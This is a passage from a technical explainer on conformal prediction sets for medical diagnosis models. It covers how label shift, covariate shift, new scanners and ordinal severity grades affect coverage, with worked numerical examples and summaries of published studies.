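3. Use the score at that point as the threshold for this candidate.

Suppose 10 of 100 calibration patients are diseased and prevalence then rises to 40%. Each diseased patient gets a weight of 0.40/0.10 = 4 and each healthy one 0.60/0.90 = 0.67, so the weights add up to 100. The unweighted threshold for 90% coverage is the 91st smallest score. If 86 healthy and 5 diseased patients score at or below it, their combined weight is 77, so the threshold has to rise. If the three highest scores all belong to diseased patients, the 98 lowest scores have a combined weight of 92 and the 99 lowest a weight of 96. For the candidate label "healthy", adding the new patient's weight brings the total to 100.7. The threshold is the 98th smallest score, because 90% of that total is 90.6.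 For "diseased", the total is 104 and 90% of it is 93.6, so the threshold is the 99th smallest score.

The ranking proof still works with one change. Earlier, each of the 101 patients was equally likely to be the new one, but now a diseased patient is six times as likely as a healthy one (4 divided by 0.67), so each position in the ranking gets a probability proportional to its weight. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that coverage is at least 90% if the weights are exactly right. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same method for covariate shift, where the mix of patients or images changes, but the weight then depends on the model's entire input, while label shift needs only one weight per diagnosis.

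Weighting makes the threshold less stable. In the example, ten diseased patients carry 40% of the weight, and by a standard formula the 100 weighted cases are equivalent to about 50 unweighted ones.

Weighting also restores only overall coverage. Suppose a centre where 40% of patients are diseased passes its system to a clinic where 10% are. The weights reduce the influence of the diseased cases, so the threshold may fall until the sets cover 95% of healthy patients and 45% of diseased ones, which meets the 90% target. Diseased patients could be worse off than without the weighting.

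### Estimating the new prevalence

A hospital may know the new prevalence from its records or from epidemiological studies. If it doesn't, it can estimate the prevalence from the model's predictions for new patients, without knowing their diagnoses. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) developed the usual method in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*.

Suppose the model flags 80% of diseased and 10% of healthy calibration patients. If it flags 38% of the patients in the new clinic, and π is the unknown prevalence there, then 0.80π + 0.10(1−π) = 0.38, which gives π = 0.28/0.70 = 40%. With more diagnoses, the same reasoning gives one equation for each label the model can predict:

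C w = μ

Here C is the confusion matrix, whose entries are the shares of calibration patients with each combination of predicted and true diagnosis. The vector μ contains the share of new patients who get each prediction, and solving for w gives the weights. The model can be inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but C must be invertible. With two labels, this means the model must flag diseased and healthy patients at different rates. Every diagnosis in the new clinic must also occur in the calibration data.

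An alternative, maximum likelihood estimation, finds the prevalences that best fit the model's probabilities for the new patients. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) reports that this method does worse than the confusion matrix when used naively. Podkopaev and Ramdas report that it tends to do better if the developer first calibrates the probabilities.

Solving the equations can magnify small errors, as *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) points out. In the example, the last step divides by 0.70, the difference between the two flagging rates. Among 100 new patients, the flagged share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which becomes 7 points of prevalence after the division. For a weak model that flags 50% of diseased and 30% of healthy patients, the divisor is 0.20, and the same error becomes about 25 points. The flagging rates are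 also estimates, so they add error of their own. If the calibration sample contains ten diseased patients and the model happens to flag nine or seven of them instead of eight, the estimated prevalence is 35% or 47%.

Underestimating prevalence lowers coverage more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. Suppose the target is 90% coverage, the true prevalence is 40%, and the sets cover 99% of healthy patients. A hospital that believes the prevalence is 30% will calculate that it can reach the target by covering 69% of diseased patients, but its true coverage will be 87%. If it believes the prevalence is 50%, it will cover 81% of diseased patients, and its true coverage will be 92%. Because the first error lowers coverage by 3 points and the second raises it by only 2, prevalence estimates that are right on average still give coverage slightly below the target on average. Li, Han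 and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, found a shortfall of this kind in a simulation with 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove a coverage guarantee for estimated weights, but it holds only in the limit, as the samples used for estimation grow.

Si, Park and colleagues (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, obtain a guarantee that holds for finite samples. They compute a confidence interval for every entry of the matrix and every predicted share, carry these intervals through the solution of the equations, and choose a threshold that is safe for all the weights still possible. They report that in tests, which included chest X-rays and heart disease data, the sets kept their guarantee and were smaller than those of several competing methods. The method becomes more conservative with more diagnoses, because all the intervals have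 to hold at once. Two diagnoses require 6 intervals, and eight require 72. Li, Han and Ma consider the resulting ranges for the weights too wide to be very useful in practice. They replace the step-by-step solution with a set of linear constraints, which provably never gives wider ranges, although they tested it only on non-medical data.

### Thresholds that hold at any prevalence

Separate thresholds for each diagnosis, described in the previous section, avoid the estimate because their coverage does not depend on prevalence, as long as each disease looks the same in both places. Their coverage guarantee also holds for finite samples, unlike the guarantee for estimated weights.

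Separate thresholds make the sets longer. In the opening example, the sets have to include the disease for 90% of diseased patients instead of 45%, so they also include it for more of the healthy patients. Podkopaev and Ramdas measured this in a simulation with three overlapping classes. With about 350 calibration cases and unchanged prevalence, separate thresholds gave longer sets than a single one. When prevalence changed, the sets were about as long as those from correctly weighted cases, so much of the extra length was needed anyway. With only about 100 calibration cases, separate thresholds again gave longer sets.

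Even when coverage holds, the meaning of a set depends on how common the disease is. Suppose the disease appears in the sets of 90% of diseased and 30% of healthy patients. Where prevalence is 40%, two thirds of the patients whose sets include the disease have it. At 10%, a quarter do, and at 1%, only 3%. A doctor who moves from a referral centre to a screening programme should give much less weight to the disease appearing in a set.

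### Medical experiments that vary prevalence

The broadest experiment tested the model's probabilities rather than prediction sets. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, trained networks for 30 medical image tasks, including X-rays, endoscopy and microscopy. They tested the networks on samples in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. The probabilities became less accurate as the imbalance grew. Temperature scaling did not solve the problem, but a correction that used the new prevalences kept the error in the probabilities close to zero. For the two-label tasks, this correction cut the rate of wrong decisions by a quarter on average. Of 53 published works that used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

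A similar correction can be harmful when a hospital combines it with a single conformal threshold. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, studied models that predicted death from lung cancer within 24 months. They trained one model on clinical data and another on measurements from scans, then applied both to a second group of 123 patients with a lower death rate (28 deaths, or 22.8%). In each of 200 random splits of this group, they used 31 patients to adjust the probabilities to the new prevalence, 31 to compute thresholds for 90% coverage, and 61 for testing. Patients whose set contained only "survives" skipped human review, and everyone else went to a doctor.

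| Rule | Clinical model: sent to review | Clinical model: deaths that skipped review | Scan model: sent to review | Scan model: deaths that skipped review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, original probabilities | 100% | 0% | 47.8% | 41.1% |
| One threshold, adjusted probabilities | 42.5% | 39.0% | 47.8% | 41.0% |
| Threshold per outcome | 95.6% | 1.7% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| Conformal method that assumes label shift | 100% | 0% | 8.0% | 84.5% |

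For the clinical model, the adjustment barely changed overall coverage, from 91.7% to 91.0%, but coverage among the patients who died fell from 100% to 61.0%. This is consistent with the guarantee, because 90% overall coverage ensures coverage of only 1 − 0.10/π among patients who have the event, where π is their share of all patients. At a prevalence of 22.8%, that minimum is 56%.

The adjustment shifts all the probabilities without changing their order, so it cannot affect the sets built with a separate threshold for each outcome. Those sets protected the patients who died, but mainly by sending nearly everyone to review. The 31 calibration patients included only 7.1 deaths on average, fewer than the nine needed for a finite threshold at 90%. The researchers attribute the high review rate to this shortage, but that is probably not the whole explanation. With 61 calibration patients, 99%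 of the splits had enough deaths, yet 85% of patients still went to review. A sample of 61 includes about 14 deaths, so the threshold is still usually the highest score among them. The model may also separate the two outcomes poorly.

The method that assumes label shift failed badly with the scan model. It let 92% of patients skip review, and 20.8% of those who skipped it died, almost the same share as in the whole group. Since it missed 84.5% of the deaths, its overall coverage can't have been much above 81%. The weights may have been wrong, or the two groups may have differed in more than their death rates, and the audit does not separate these explanations. All the figures depend on the same 28 deaths and varied widely between splits. For example, the 39.0% has a standard deviation of 21.5 points.

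### When the disease itself looks different

Both repairs assume that patients with a given diagnosis look the same in the old and new settings. Godau and colleagues advise checking first that the disease causes the image. A tumour changes the appearance of tissue, so this assumption is plausible for diagnosis from pathology slides. It fits the lung cancer outcome less well, because the tumour's state affects whether a patient dies within two years, not the reverse.

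Even when a disease causes what appears in an image, it can look different in another setting. Screening finds many early cases, while a referral centre sees more advanced ones. Patients without the disease also differ, because many at a referral centre have symptoms that resemble it. Epidemiologists call the resulting change in a test's performance the spectrum effect. According to Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, a test developed where disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rare. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* presents evidence from tissue diagnosis of the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* and notes that sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish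 spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, studied data from 1,781 women and found that the accuracy of cervical smears varied with the study setting and the woman's age, among other factors.

A separate threshold for each diagnosis no longer guarantees coverage when the mix of early and advanced cases changes. Suppose a threshold covers 95% of advanced cases and 80% of early ones. In a referral centre where two thirds of cases are advanced, it covers 90% of diseased patients. In a screening programme where only a fifth are advanced, it covers 83%. If the sets also cover 97% of healthy people and 1% of those screened have the disease, overall coverage is still 96.9%, well above the target. Treating early and advanced disease as two diagnoses with their own thresholds would fix this problem, but a referral centre may have few early cases to calibrate on.

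Spectrum effects also distort the estimate of prevalence, because the flagging rates come from the old setting. *Lessons learned from applying established cut-off values of questionnaires* tested two published scoring rules for a disorder involving distressing physical symptoms on unselected primary care patients. One rule flagged 9% of them and the other 23%. The 9% was incompatible with the first rule's published accuracy, which had been measured where the disorder was common. Similarly, if the model in the earlier example, which flags 10% of healthy patients, flagged only 9% of all patients in a clinic, the formula would give a prevalence of −1.4%. A clearly negative estimate in a large sample shows that the old flagging rates do not apply in the new setting, but they can also be wrong when the estimate is plausible.

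Checking the assumption requires diagnoses from the new setting. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that without such data, no method can find the right threshold for every diagnosis under all possible shifts. Collecting the data is expensive where the disease is rare. A hospital needs 50 diseased patients to measure coverage among them with a standard error of about 4 points, and at a prevalence of 1% it has to screen and follow up about 5,000 people to find them.

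## New hospitals, new scanners and the passage of time

Suppose a hospital whose patients are mostly under 60 calibrates its prediction sets, then passes the system to a clinic whose patients are mostly over 60. A 70-year-old with given symptoms and test results is as likely to have heart failure in the clinic as in the hospital, but the clinic sees more 70-year-olds. This is called covariate shift, where the mix of patients or images changes but the probability of each diagnosis given a patient's findings stays the same. If the model does worse on older patients, the hospital's threshold gives too little coverage in the clinic.

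The link between findings and diagnosis can also change. If a new guideline lowers the blood pressure threshold for hypertension, a reading of 135/85 may be labelled "healthy" one year and "hypertension" the next. A new treatment likewise changes the prognosis associated with a given scan, because patients who would have died now survive. Reweighting old cases cannot fix this, because their labels are out of date.

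A new scanner changes the pixel values that a tissue produces, so a given value may no longer indicate the same tissue. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) lists magnet strength, the manufacturer's settings and patient demographics as differences that systematically break exchangeability in multi-centre brain-imaging studies.

### Weighting patients by how typical they are of the new hospital

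Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration case by the density of such patients in the new population divided by their density in the old one. Suppose 80% of calibration patients are under 60, but only half of the new clinic's patients are. A younger patient gets a weight of 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 and an older one 0.50/0.20 = 2.5. The threshold then comes from the same weighted ranking as for label shift, with the new patient's own weight included in the total. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that the threshold rises if the new population contains more patients who are hard for the model to classify, and falls if it contains more who are easy.

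With many measurements per patient, nobody knows these densities, but a classifier can estimate their ratio:

1. Collect the measurements of the calibration patients and of a sample of new patients, whose diagnoses are not needed.
2. Train a classifier to tell which of the two groups a patient belongs to.
3. If it gives a calibration patient probability p of belonging to the new group, use p/(1−p) as the weight. A constant factor in the weights cancels out.

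Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, each described by five physical variables. They created a shift by resampling the test data and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a 90% coverage target. Unweighted intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and to 91.0% with weights from either of two classifiers.

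Coverage varied more from one trial to the next, however, because a few heavily weighted cases had a large influence on the threshold. A common rule of thumb for the number of unweighted cases that would be equally informative is the effective sample size:

(Σw)² / Σw²

In the age example, the 500 weighted cases have an effective sample size of 320. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran the unweighted method without a shift on samples of the effective size, coverage varied about as much as it did with weighting.

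### When the two populations barely overlap

Suppose only 10 of the 500 calibration patients belong to a group that makes up 90% of the new hospital's patients. Each of the ten gets a weight of 0.90/0.02 = 45, and each of the others gets a weight of about 0.1. The effective sample size is about 12. For a new patient from this group, the threshold is at least the highest score among those ten. With only eight such calibration patients, the threshold would be infinite, and the prediction set for new patients from this group would include every diagnosis.

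The theorem also requires that every kind of patient in the new hospital can occur in the old one. *KMM-CP* (2026) states this condition formally, and a new scanner may violate it. If a classifier can tell the two scanners' images apart perfectly, the calibration images get a weight of zero and the new ones an infinite weight. Tibshirani and colleagues had a mild form of this problem when one of their classifiers gave some cases a probability of exactly 1, so they limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. This limit keeps the weights finite but adds no information about the new scanner's images. With 500 calibration images at 0.01 and a new image at 0.99, the new image has 95% of the total weight, so its set contains every diagnosis.

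Effective sample size can also fail to reflect the effect of a few very large weights. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which a small group has a weight of about 21 and everyone else has a weight of about 0.99. The formula reduces the effective sample size by less than a quarter, but guarantees that depend on the largest weight are as weak as if the sample were 21 times smaller.

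Weights based on a single variable are easier to estimate. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital that shares with another only the fraction of its patients with a certain characteristic, such as being female. If the two hospitals differ in nothing else, that fraction is enough to compute the weights. With richer data, weighting may not help. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* applied thresholds for each subtype of pancreatic cancer to a different group of patients, and coverage was 84.7% with or without weights, against a 95% target. The sets contained about one label each, so the model probably made its mistakes in the new group with high confidence.

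### How much coverage a shift can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, limit the damage without assuming any particular kind of shift. Their measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For independent patients, the loss of coverage is at most

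2 × Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ is the distance between the distribution that calibration case i came from and that of the new patient, and wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user fixes in advance. If all the calibration cases come from a hospital at distance 0.03 and have equal weights, coverage falls by at most 6 percentage points.

When change is gradual, recent patients can be given more weight, for example 0.99 for the latest case, 0.99² for the one before and so on. If the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 with each patient, coverage falls by at most 2 points, and the weighted sample gives about as much information as 200 equally weighted cases. After a sudden change, such as a new scanner, the maximum loss of coverage is 0.99 to the power of the number of labelled cases since then, which is 37 points after 100 cases and 5 points after 300.

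Unlike the density ratio, these weights don't reduce coverage if nothing has changed. But a hospital can't calculate its loss of coverage from the formula because, according to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), estimating the total variation distance is impractical without knowing the two densities. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces that distance with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is often much smaller and so gives a tighter limit on the loss. Barber and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new patients don't resemble the old ones at all.

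### Prostate biopsies from other laboratories

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) ran the most detailed medical test of these problems in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*. They used biopsies from a Stockholm screening trial of men aged 50 to 69, training neural networks on 6,951 and calibrating on 837 from 123 other men. They set separate thresholds for "benign" and "cancer", with a coverage target of 99.9%. A biopsy whose prediction set contained both labels would go to a pathologist.

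| Test biopsies | Errors of the model alone | Sets without the true label | Sets with both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 794 from the same laboratory and scanners | 14 (2%) | 1 (0.1%) | 175 (22%) |
| 179 with unusual tissue | 44 (25%) | 3 (2%) | 143 (80%) |

The drop from 14 errors to 1 is partly due to the option of not answering. Sending the 22% of biopsies with the least confident predictions to a pathologist would also have removed many of the errors, but Olsson and colleagues did not make that comparison. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* cites their study when it objects to using one-label sets to select accurate predictions. One-label sets can be wrong much more often than the coverage target suggests, but this matters less at Olsson and colleagues' target, because so few sets miss the true label that the one-label sets must be nearly always right.

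The calibration set was too small to support the 99.9% target, which requires 999 cases of each label. It had 471 benign biopsies and 366 cancers. The researchers computed each p-value as the share of calibration cases with more extreme scores, without adding 1, so a label dropped out of the prediction set once it scored worse than every calibration case. This rule guarantees an error rate of at most 1/472 (0.2%) for benign biopsies and 1/367 (0.3%) for cancers. The one observed error is consistent with these rates.

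The unusual tissue included benign conditions that look like cancer and rare forms of cancer. Of 108 benign biopsies, 106 got both labels and two got only "cancer", so none was correctly labelled as only "benign". That is safe but leaves all the work to the pathologist. Olsson and colleagues say an empty set typically indicates that a case is very different from the training data, but none of the 179 biopsies produced one.

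The researchers isolated the effect of the scanner by scanning 449 slides on two makes of machine and training a model only on images from one of them. The prediction sets met their error limits on images from that make, but errors exceeded the limit at every coverage target on images of the same tissue from the other. The sets were also invalid on 330 slides from another Stockholm laboratory and 1,220 from Stavanger in Norway, which used different scanners.

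Olsson and colleagues present this failure as a way to detect a shift. A statistical test needed 49 biopsies to detect the new scanner, 10 for the Stockholm laboratory and 12 for Stavanger. The shifts were probably large, since so few biopsies were enough, and a subtler one would take more cases to find. The study was retrospective, so it does not show how quickly a working laboratory would have noticed the shifts.

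They also predicted the cancer's grade, on which pathologists often disagree. Twenty-three specialists had independently graded 87 biopsies. Sets with a 67% target contained 65% of the specialists' votes, and sets with an 80% target contained 83%, so the sets reflected the disagreement quite well on familiar material.

### Evidence from other hospitals and devices

The *Pitfalls* study trained its tumour classifier on images from three clinics. When the researchers also tested it on images from two other clinics, coverage missed its targets. In a second experiment, on seven skin conditions, coverage was uneven even without a shift. It was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for the other six conditions, including melanoma. When the researchers grouped the seven conditions into "benign" and "malignant", the distinction that matters most for treatment, most sets contained both.

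Later studies report losses of very different sizes. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* applied a skin lesion classifier to smartphone photographs. Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, calibrated on 366 retinal photographs from an Indian eye hospital and tested on other collections. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) applied kidney disease models built on a small public dataset to MIMIC, a large American database of hospital records.

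| Task (90% target) | Coverage on familiar data | Coverage on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 90.4% | 84.2% |
| Retinopathy, tested on the Messidor-2 collection (APS score) | close to 90% | 63.2% |
| Kidney disease | up to 97% | 22–25% |

The skin study used a separate threshold for each diagnosis, so a change in prevalence alone should not have lowered coverage for any of them. The drop in coverage more likely came from changes in the images, although coverage on the new photographs varied by about 5 points between training runs. In the retinal study, both the images and the prevalence changed. Severe retinopathy made up 5% of the training photographs and 18% of those in IDRiD, another test collection, where one network's 95% sets covered only 75% of the severe cases.

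The kidney result is worse than choosing between two labels at random, so the models may have given almost every patient the same label. Their sets still looked informative. For two of the models, at least 99% of sets contained a single label, but coverage was about 24%, so roughly three quarters of those labels were wrong.

Good average coverage across many hospitals may conceal failures in some of them. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026), You, Ou and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from 106,488 records at 82 American hospitals. They set separate thresholds for patients with and without a certain measurement on record, such as a laboratory test. When they pooled the hospitals, this cut the largest coverage error among these groups from 4.0 to 2.1 percentage points for a logistic regression model. When they examined each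 hospital separately, the gain shrank for all three models tested, and for one model the separate thresholds did worse than a single threshold. Pooling had hidden some of the errors because too much coverage at one hospital cancelled out too little at another.

### Repairing the sets

The remedies differ in how many confirmed diagnoses they need and in what they guarantee:

| Remedy | Confirmed diagnoses from the new setting | Guarantee |
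|---|---|---|
| Weighting for the mix of patients | None | Average coverage, if only the mix has changed and the weights are right |
| Recalibrating locally | A few hundred, and more after each change | Average coverage at that hospital |
| Calibrating jointly with other hospitals | Some from each member | Average coverage over the members |
| Updating the threshold continually | A steady stream | The long-run error rate |
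| Monitoring coverage | A regular sample | None, but it can reveal a failure |

**Recalibrating on local cases** is the simplest repair, because it restores exchangeability whatever caused the shift. The *Pitfalls* study regained its target coverage at the unfamiliar clinics after recalibrating on 1,000 of their images. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* recalibrated on 1,000 images from a new collection, and coverage on another 1,000 was 94.6%, 90.2% and 80.4% for targets of 95%, 90% and 80%. With 200 separate patients, the Beta distribution gives a standard deviation of coverage of about 2 percentage points, but a thousand image tiles from a few slides are probably much less useful for calibration than a thousand patients.

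Recalibration does not improve the model. If a kidney model is right for 24% of patients, sets with 90% coverage must include both labels for at least 66% of patients.

**Federated calibration** lets hospitals pool their calibration cases without sharing patient records. Each hospital computes scores on its own labelled cases and sends only the scores, or a summary of them, to a central server, which sets the threshold. *Distribution-Free Federated Learning with Conformal Predictions* (2021) proposed combining this with joint training of a model for medical images. The guarantee applies to the average over hospitals. *When Average Calibration Fails* (2026) tested a pooled threshold on brain tumour scans from many institutions. The threshold met its limit on missed tumour tissue on average, but 40% of the hospitals exceeded the limit. Wen, Simeone and Xing's *Efficient Federated Conformal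 Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (2026) extends the method to give guarantees for groups that the hospitals name in advance, which can include the hospitals themselves. A hospital outside the network still needs its own cases to check whether the shared threshold suits its patients.

**Adaptive conformal inference**, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), changes the error rate used to build the sets after each confirmed diagnosis:

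αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if patient t's set missed the correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.001. These changes balance when the sets miss the correct diagnosis for one patient in ten. Because a set that lists every diagnosis cannot miss, αₜ can't drift far below 0, and summing the updates gives a limit on the long-run error that holds under any shift. The average error rate is within 9.1 points of the target after 1,000 patients and within 0.9 points after 10,000. A larger step gives a tighter limit but makes the sets change size more abruptly. Because the limit applies only to the average, larger sets later can offset a run of misses during an epidemic, which does not help the patients whose diagnoses were missed.

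The formula assumes that each diagnosis arrives before the next patient. In a clinic that sees 50 patients a day and waits ten working days for biopsy results, 500 patients are seen before the first correction. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves a guarantee for a related method when labels are up to D rounds late, but some of its error terms grow D-fold. The delay depends on the task. Deaths in intensive care are known by the time patients leave hospital, whereas the outcomes for a model that predicts death within 24 months can take two years to confirm. As *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) points out, late feedback helps only if it is still informative about current patients.

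Hospitals never learn the true diagnosis of some patients. If doctors take biopsies only when a set contains "cancer", nobody finds the cancers that the sets missed, and the measured error rate is lower than the true one. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* reports that conformal predictors can remain valid, in a weaker sense, when they receive feedback on only some cases, such as every tenth. A hospital could apply this by having an expert check a fixed fraction of patients, whatever their sets contain.

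To monitor coverage, a hospital needs a sample of patients with confirmed diagnoses. With about 200 patients, it has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in coverage from 90% to 84%, while five are usually enough to detect a fall to 24%. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that conformal monitoring reacts only after the prediction sets have grown and does not identify the kind of shift or the patients affected.

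A hospital can monitor set size from the first day because this doesn't require confirmed diagnoses. On the smartphone photographs, the share of one-label sets fell from 51% to 26%, which would have been a useful warning. With the kidney models, nearly every set contained one label even though coverage was 24%, so a hospital monitoring only set size would have missed the problem.

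## Severity grades and mistakes of unequal cost

Radiologists grade narrowing of the spinal canal (stenosis) on an MRI scan as none, mild, moderate or severe, and ophthalmologists use five grades for diabetic retinopathy. The scores described so far treat such grades as unrelated labels, like melanoma and naevus, so a prediction set can contain "mild" and "severe" but not "moderate". The error rate doesn't reflect the order either. A set that contains only "mild" counts as one miss whether the true grade is moderate or severe.

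### Sets without gaps

Lu, Angelopoulos and Pomerantz (2022), in *Improving Trustworthiness of AI Disease Severity Rating in Medical Imaging*, proposed ordinal adaptive prediction sets, which always consist of neighbouring grades:

1. Start with the grade the model considers most likely.
2. Look at the grade just below the set and the grade just above it, and add the likelier of the two.
3. Stop when the probabilities in the set add up to a threshold λ.

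The threshold is the smallest λ at which the sets contain the true grade for at least ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ of the n calibration cases. Raising λ can only add grades to a set, so the ranking proof still applies.

The table shows an invented scan for which the model gives both "mild" and "severe" substantial probability. LAC uses a probability cutoff of 0.28, as in the skin example, and the ordinal method uses λ = 0.90. The last column contains a newer score, explained below.

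| Grade | Probability | LAC | Ordinal adaptive set | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | out | out | 0.448 |
| Mild | 0.42 | in | in (first, total 0.42) | 0.148 |
| Moderate | 0.13 | out | in (second, total 0.55) | 0.128 |
| Severe | 0.40 | in | in (third, total 0.95) | 0.194 |

Lu and colleagues tested the method on lower-spine MRI exams from 409 patients. An existing model had graded up to 18 sites per patient, for a total of 6,093, and they extracted the reference grades automatically from the radiologists' reports. They calibrated on 5% of the patients, tested on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. At a 90% coverage target, the ordinal sets included the reference grade for 90.1% of the gradings and contained 1.28 grades on average. Another ordinal method, which widened its sets by percentiles, produced sets averaging 3.44 of the four grades.

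LAC's sets also averaged 1.28 grades and were almost always identical to the ordinal ones. The model was accurate and had only four grades to choose from, so it almost never gave high probabilities to two grades and a low probability to a grade between them, which is the pattern that can make LAC skip a grade. Lu and colleagues expect the methods to differ when there are more grades.

Coverage was 98.6% at the highest disc, where stenosis is rare, and 83.2% at the disc between the fourth and fifth lumbar vertebrae, where the average grade was worst. "Mild" and "moderate" cases also had lower coverage than "none" and "severe" ones. Coverage varied by 2.7 percentage points between trials, more than the 1.7 points the Beta distribution predicts for about 300 independent gradings. These 300 gradings came from only 20 patients, and gradings from the same spine resemble one another, so they were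 equivalent to roughly 120 independent ones.

The researchers also examined whether large sets could identify scans that deserve a second look. Among the 70 patients with the largest average sets, a neuroradiologist found 17 with a significant imaging anomaly, mostly artefacts from metal implants, compared with five in a random sample of 70. The difference is statistically significant, though three quarters of the flagged scans had no significant anomaly.

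### The distance of a miss

*Distribution-free Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification* (2024) tests each grade as a separate hypothesis and offers versions that produce prediction sets with and without gaps between grades. Dey and colleagues (2023) force the model's probabilities to rise to a single peak and then fall, after which even LAC produces no gaps. This constraint cannot represent a patient for whom both ends of the scale are more likely than the middle.

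Haas, Killmaier and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score*, instead changed the score. With K grades, the score of a candidate grade y is

RPS(y) = 1/(K−1) × Σₖ (F(k) − 1[y ≤ k])², with k running from 1 to K−1.

F(k) is the model's total probability for grade k and all lower grades, and the bracket equals 1 if y is at or below grade k and 0 otherwise. Moving the candidate from grade k to grade k+1 changes the score by (2F(k) − 1)/(K−1). The score therefore falls until F(k) passes one half and rises afterwards, so the grades that score below any threshold are always consecutive.

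The sets are centred on the median grade, not the most likely one. In the example, "moderate" has the best score although the model gives it a probability of only 13%. Haas and colleagues favour the median because it minimises the average distance from the true grade, and they report a good balance between the length of the sets and how far they miss the true grade. But with a threshold of 0.13, the set would contain only "moderate", and a surgeon would not learn that the model gives mild and severe stenosis much higher probabilities.

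Haas and colleagues illustrate the case against gaps with survival forecasts for advanced melanoma, where some doctors expect less than a year and others more than five. They want the set to include the two middle categories, because a set with only the two extremes would understate the uncertainty. This is reasonable if the set is meant to show a range, but the wider set also lists outcomes that few of the doctors expect, and a doctor reading it can't see that opinion is split.

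### Bounding the average loss

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method whose guarantee accounts for the size of mistakes. The user assigns a loss to each possible outcome, such as the number of grades between the true grade and the nearest one in the set. The method then keeps the average loss, instead of the share of misses, at or below α.

The sets depend on a parameter λ, and a larger λ gives larger sets. For each λ, the user computes R̂(λ), the average loss on the n calibration cases. If B is the largest loss possible, the procedure chooses the smallest λ for which

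n/(n+1) × R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

With 99 calibration cases, a maximum loss of 1 and α = 0.10, the condition becomes 0.99 × R̂ + 0.01 ≤ 0.10, so the observed average loss R̂ may be at most about 0.091. This limit is slightly below 0.10 because the formula assigns the new patient, whose loss is still unknown, the maximum loss. The 99 calibration losses may add up to 9, and the new patient adds 1, which gives an average of 10/100 = 0.10.

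The proof also uses the λ that one would choose if the new patient's loss were known. The average loss of all 100 patients at that λ is at most 0.10. By exchangeability, the new patient is equally likely to be any of the 100, so their expected loss at that λ is also at most 0.10. The λ chosen in practice is at least as large, because it is calculated with the new patient's loss set to its maximum. The new patient's expected loss at the chosen λ is therefore no higher, provided that a patient's loss never rises as the sets grow.

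If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the procedure is ordinary conformal prediction. At most 9 of the 99 calibration cases may be misses, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score, as before. The guarantee also has the same limits. Other methods, such as risk-controlling prediction sets, limit the loss with high probability over the calibration sample, but they need more data.

A hospital could penalise missed severe disease more heavily by setting the loss to 1 when the set omits severe stenosis in a patient who has it, and to 0.2 when it omits any other true grade. As with rare diseases, though, the average loss can stay below α even if the system misses every severe case. The hospital can prevent this by averaging the loss over severe patients only, which amounts to setting a separate threshold for severe disease.

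Larger weights also require more calibration data. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) gives the minimum number of calibration cases as B/α − 1, where B is the worst loss. At α = 0.05, this is 19 cases if B is 1 and 199 if B is 10.

### Losses that can rise

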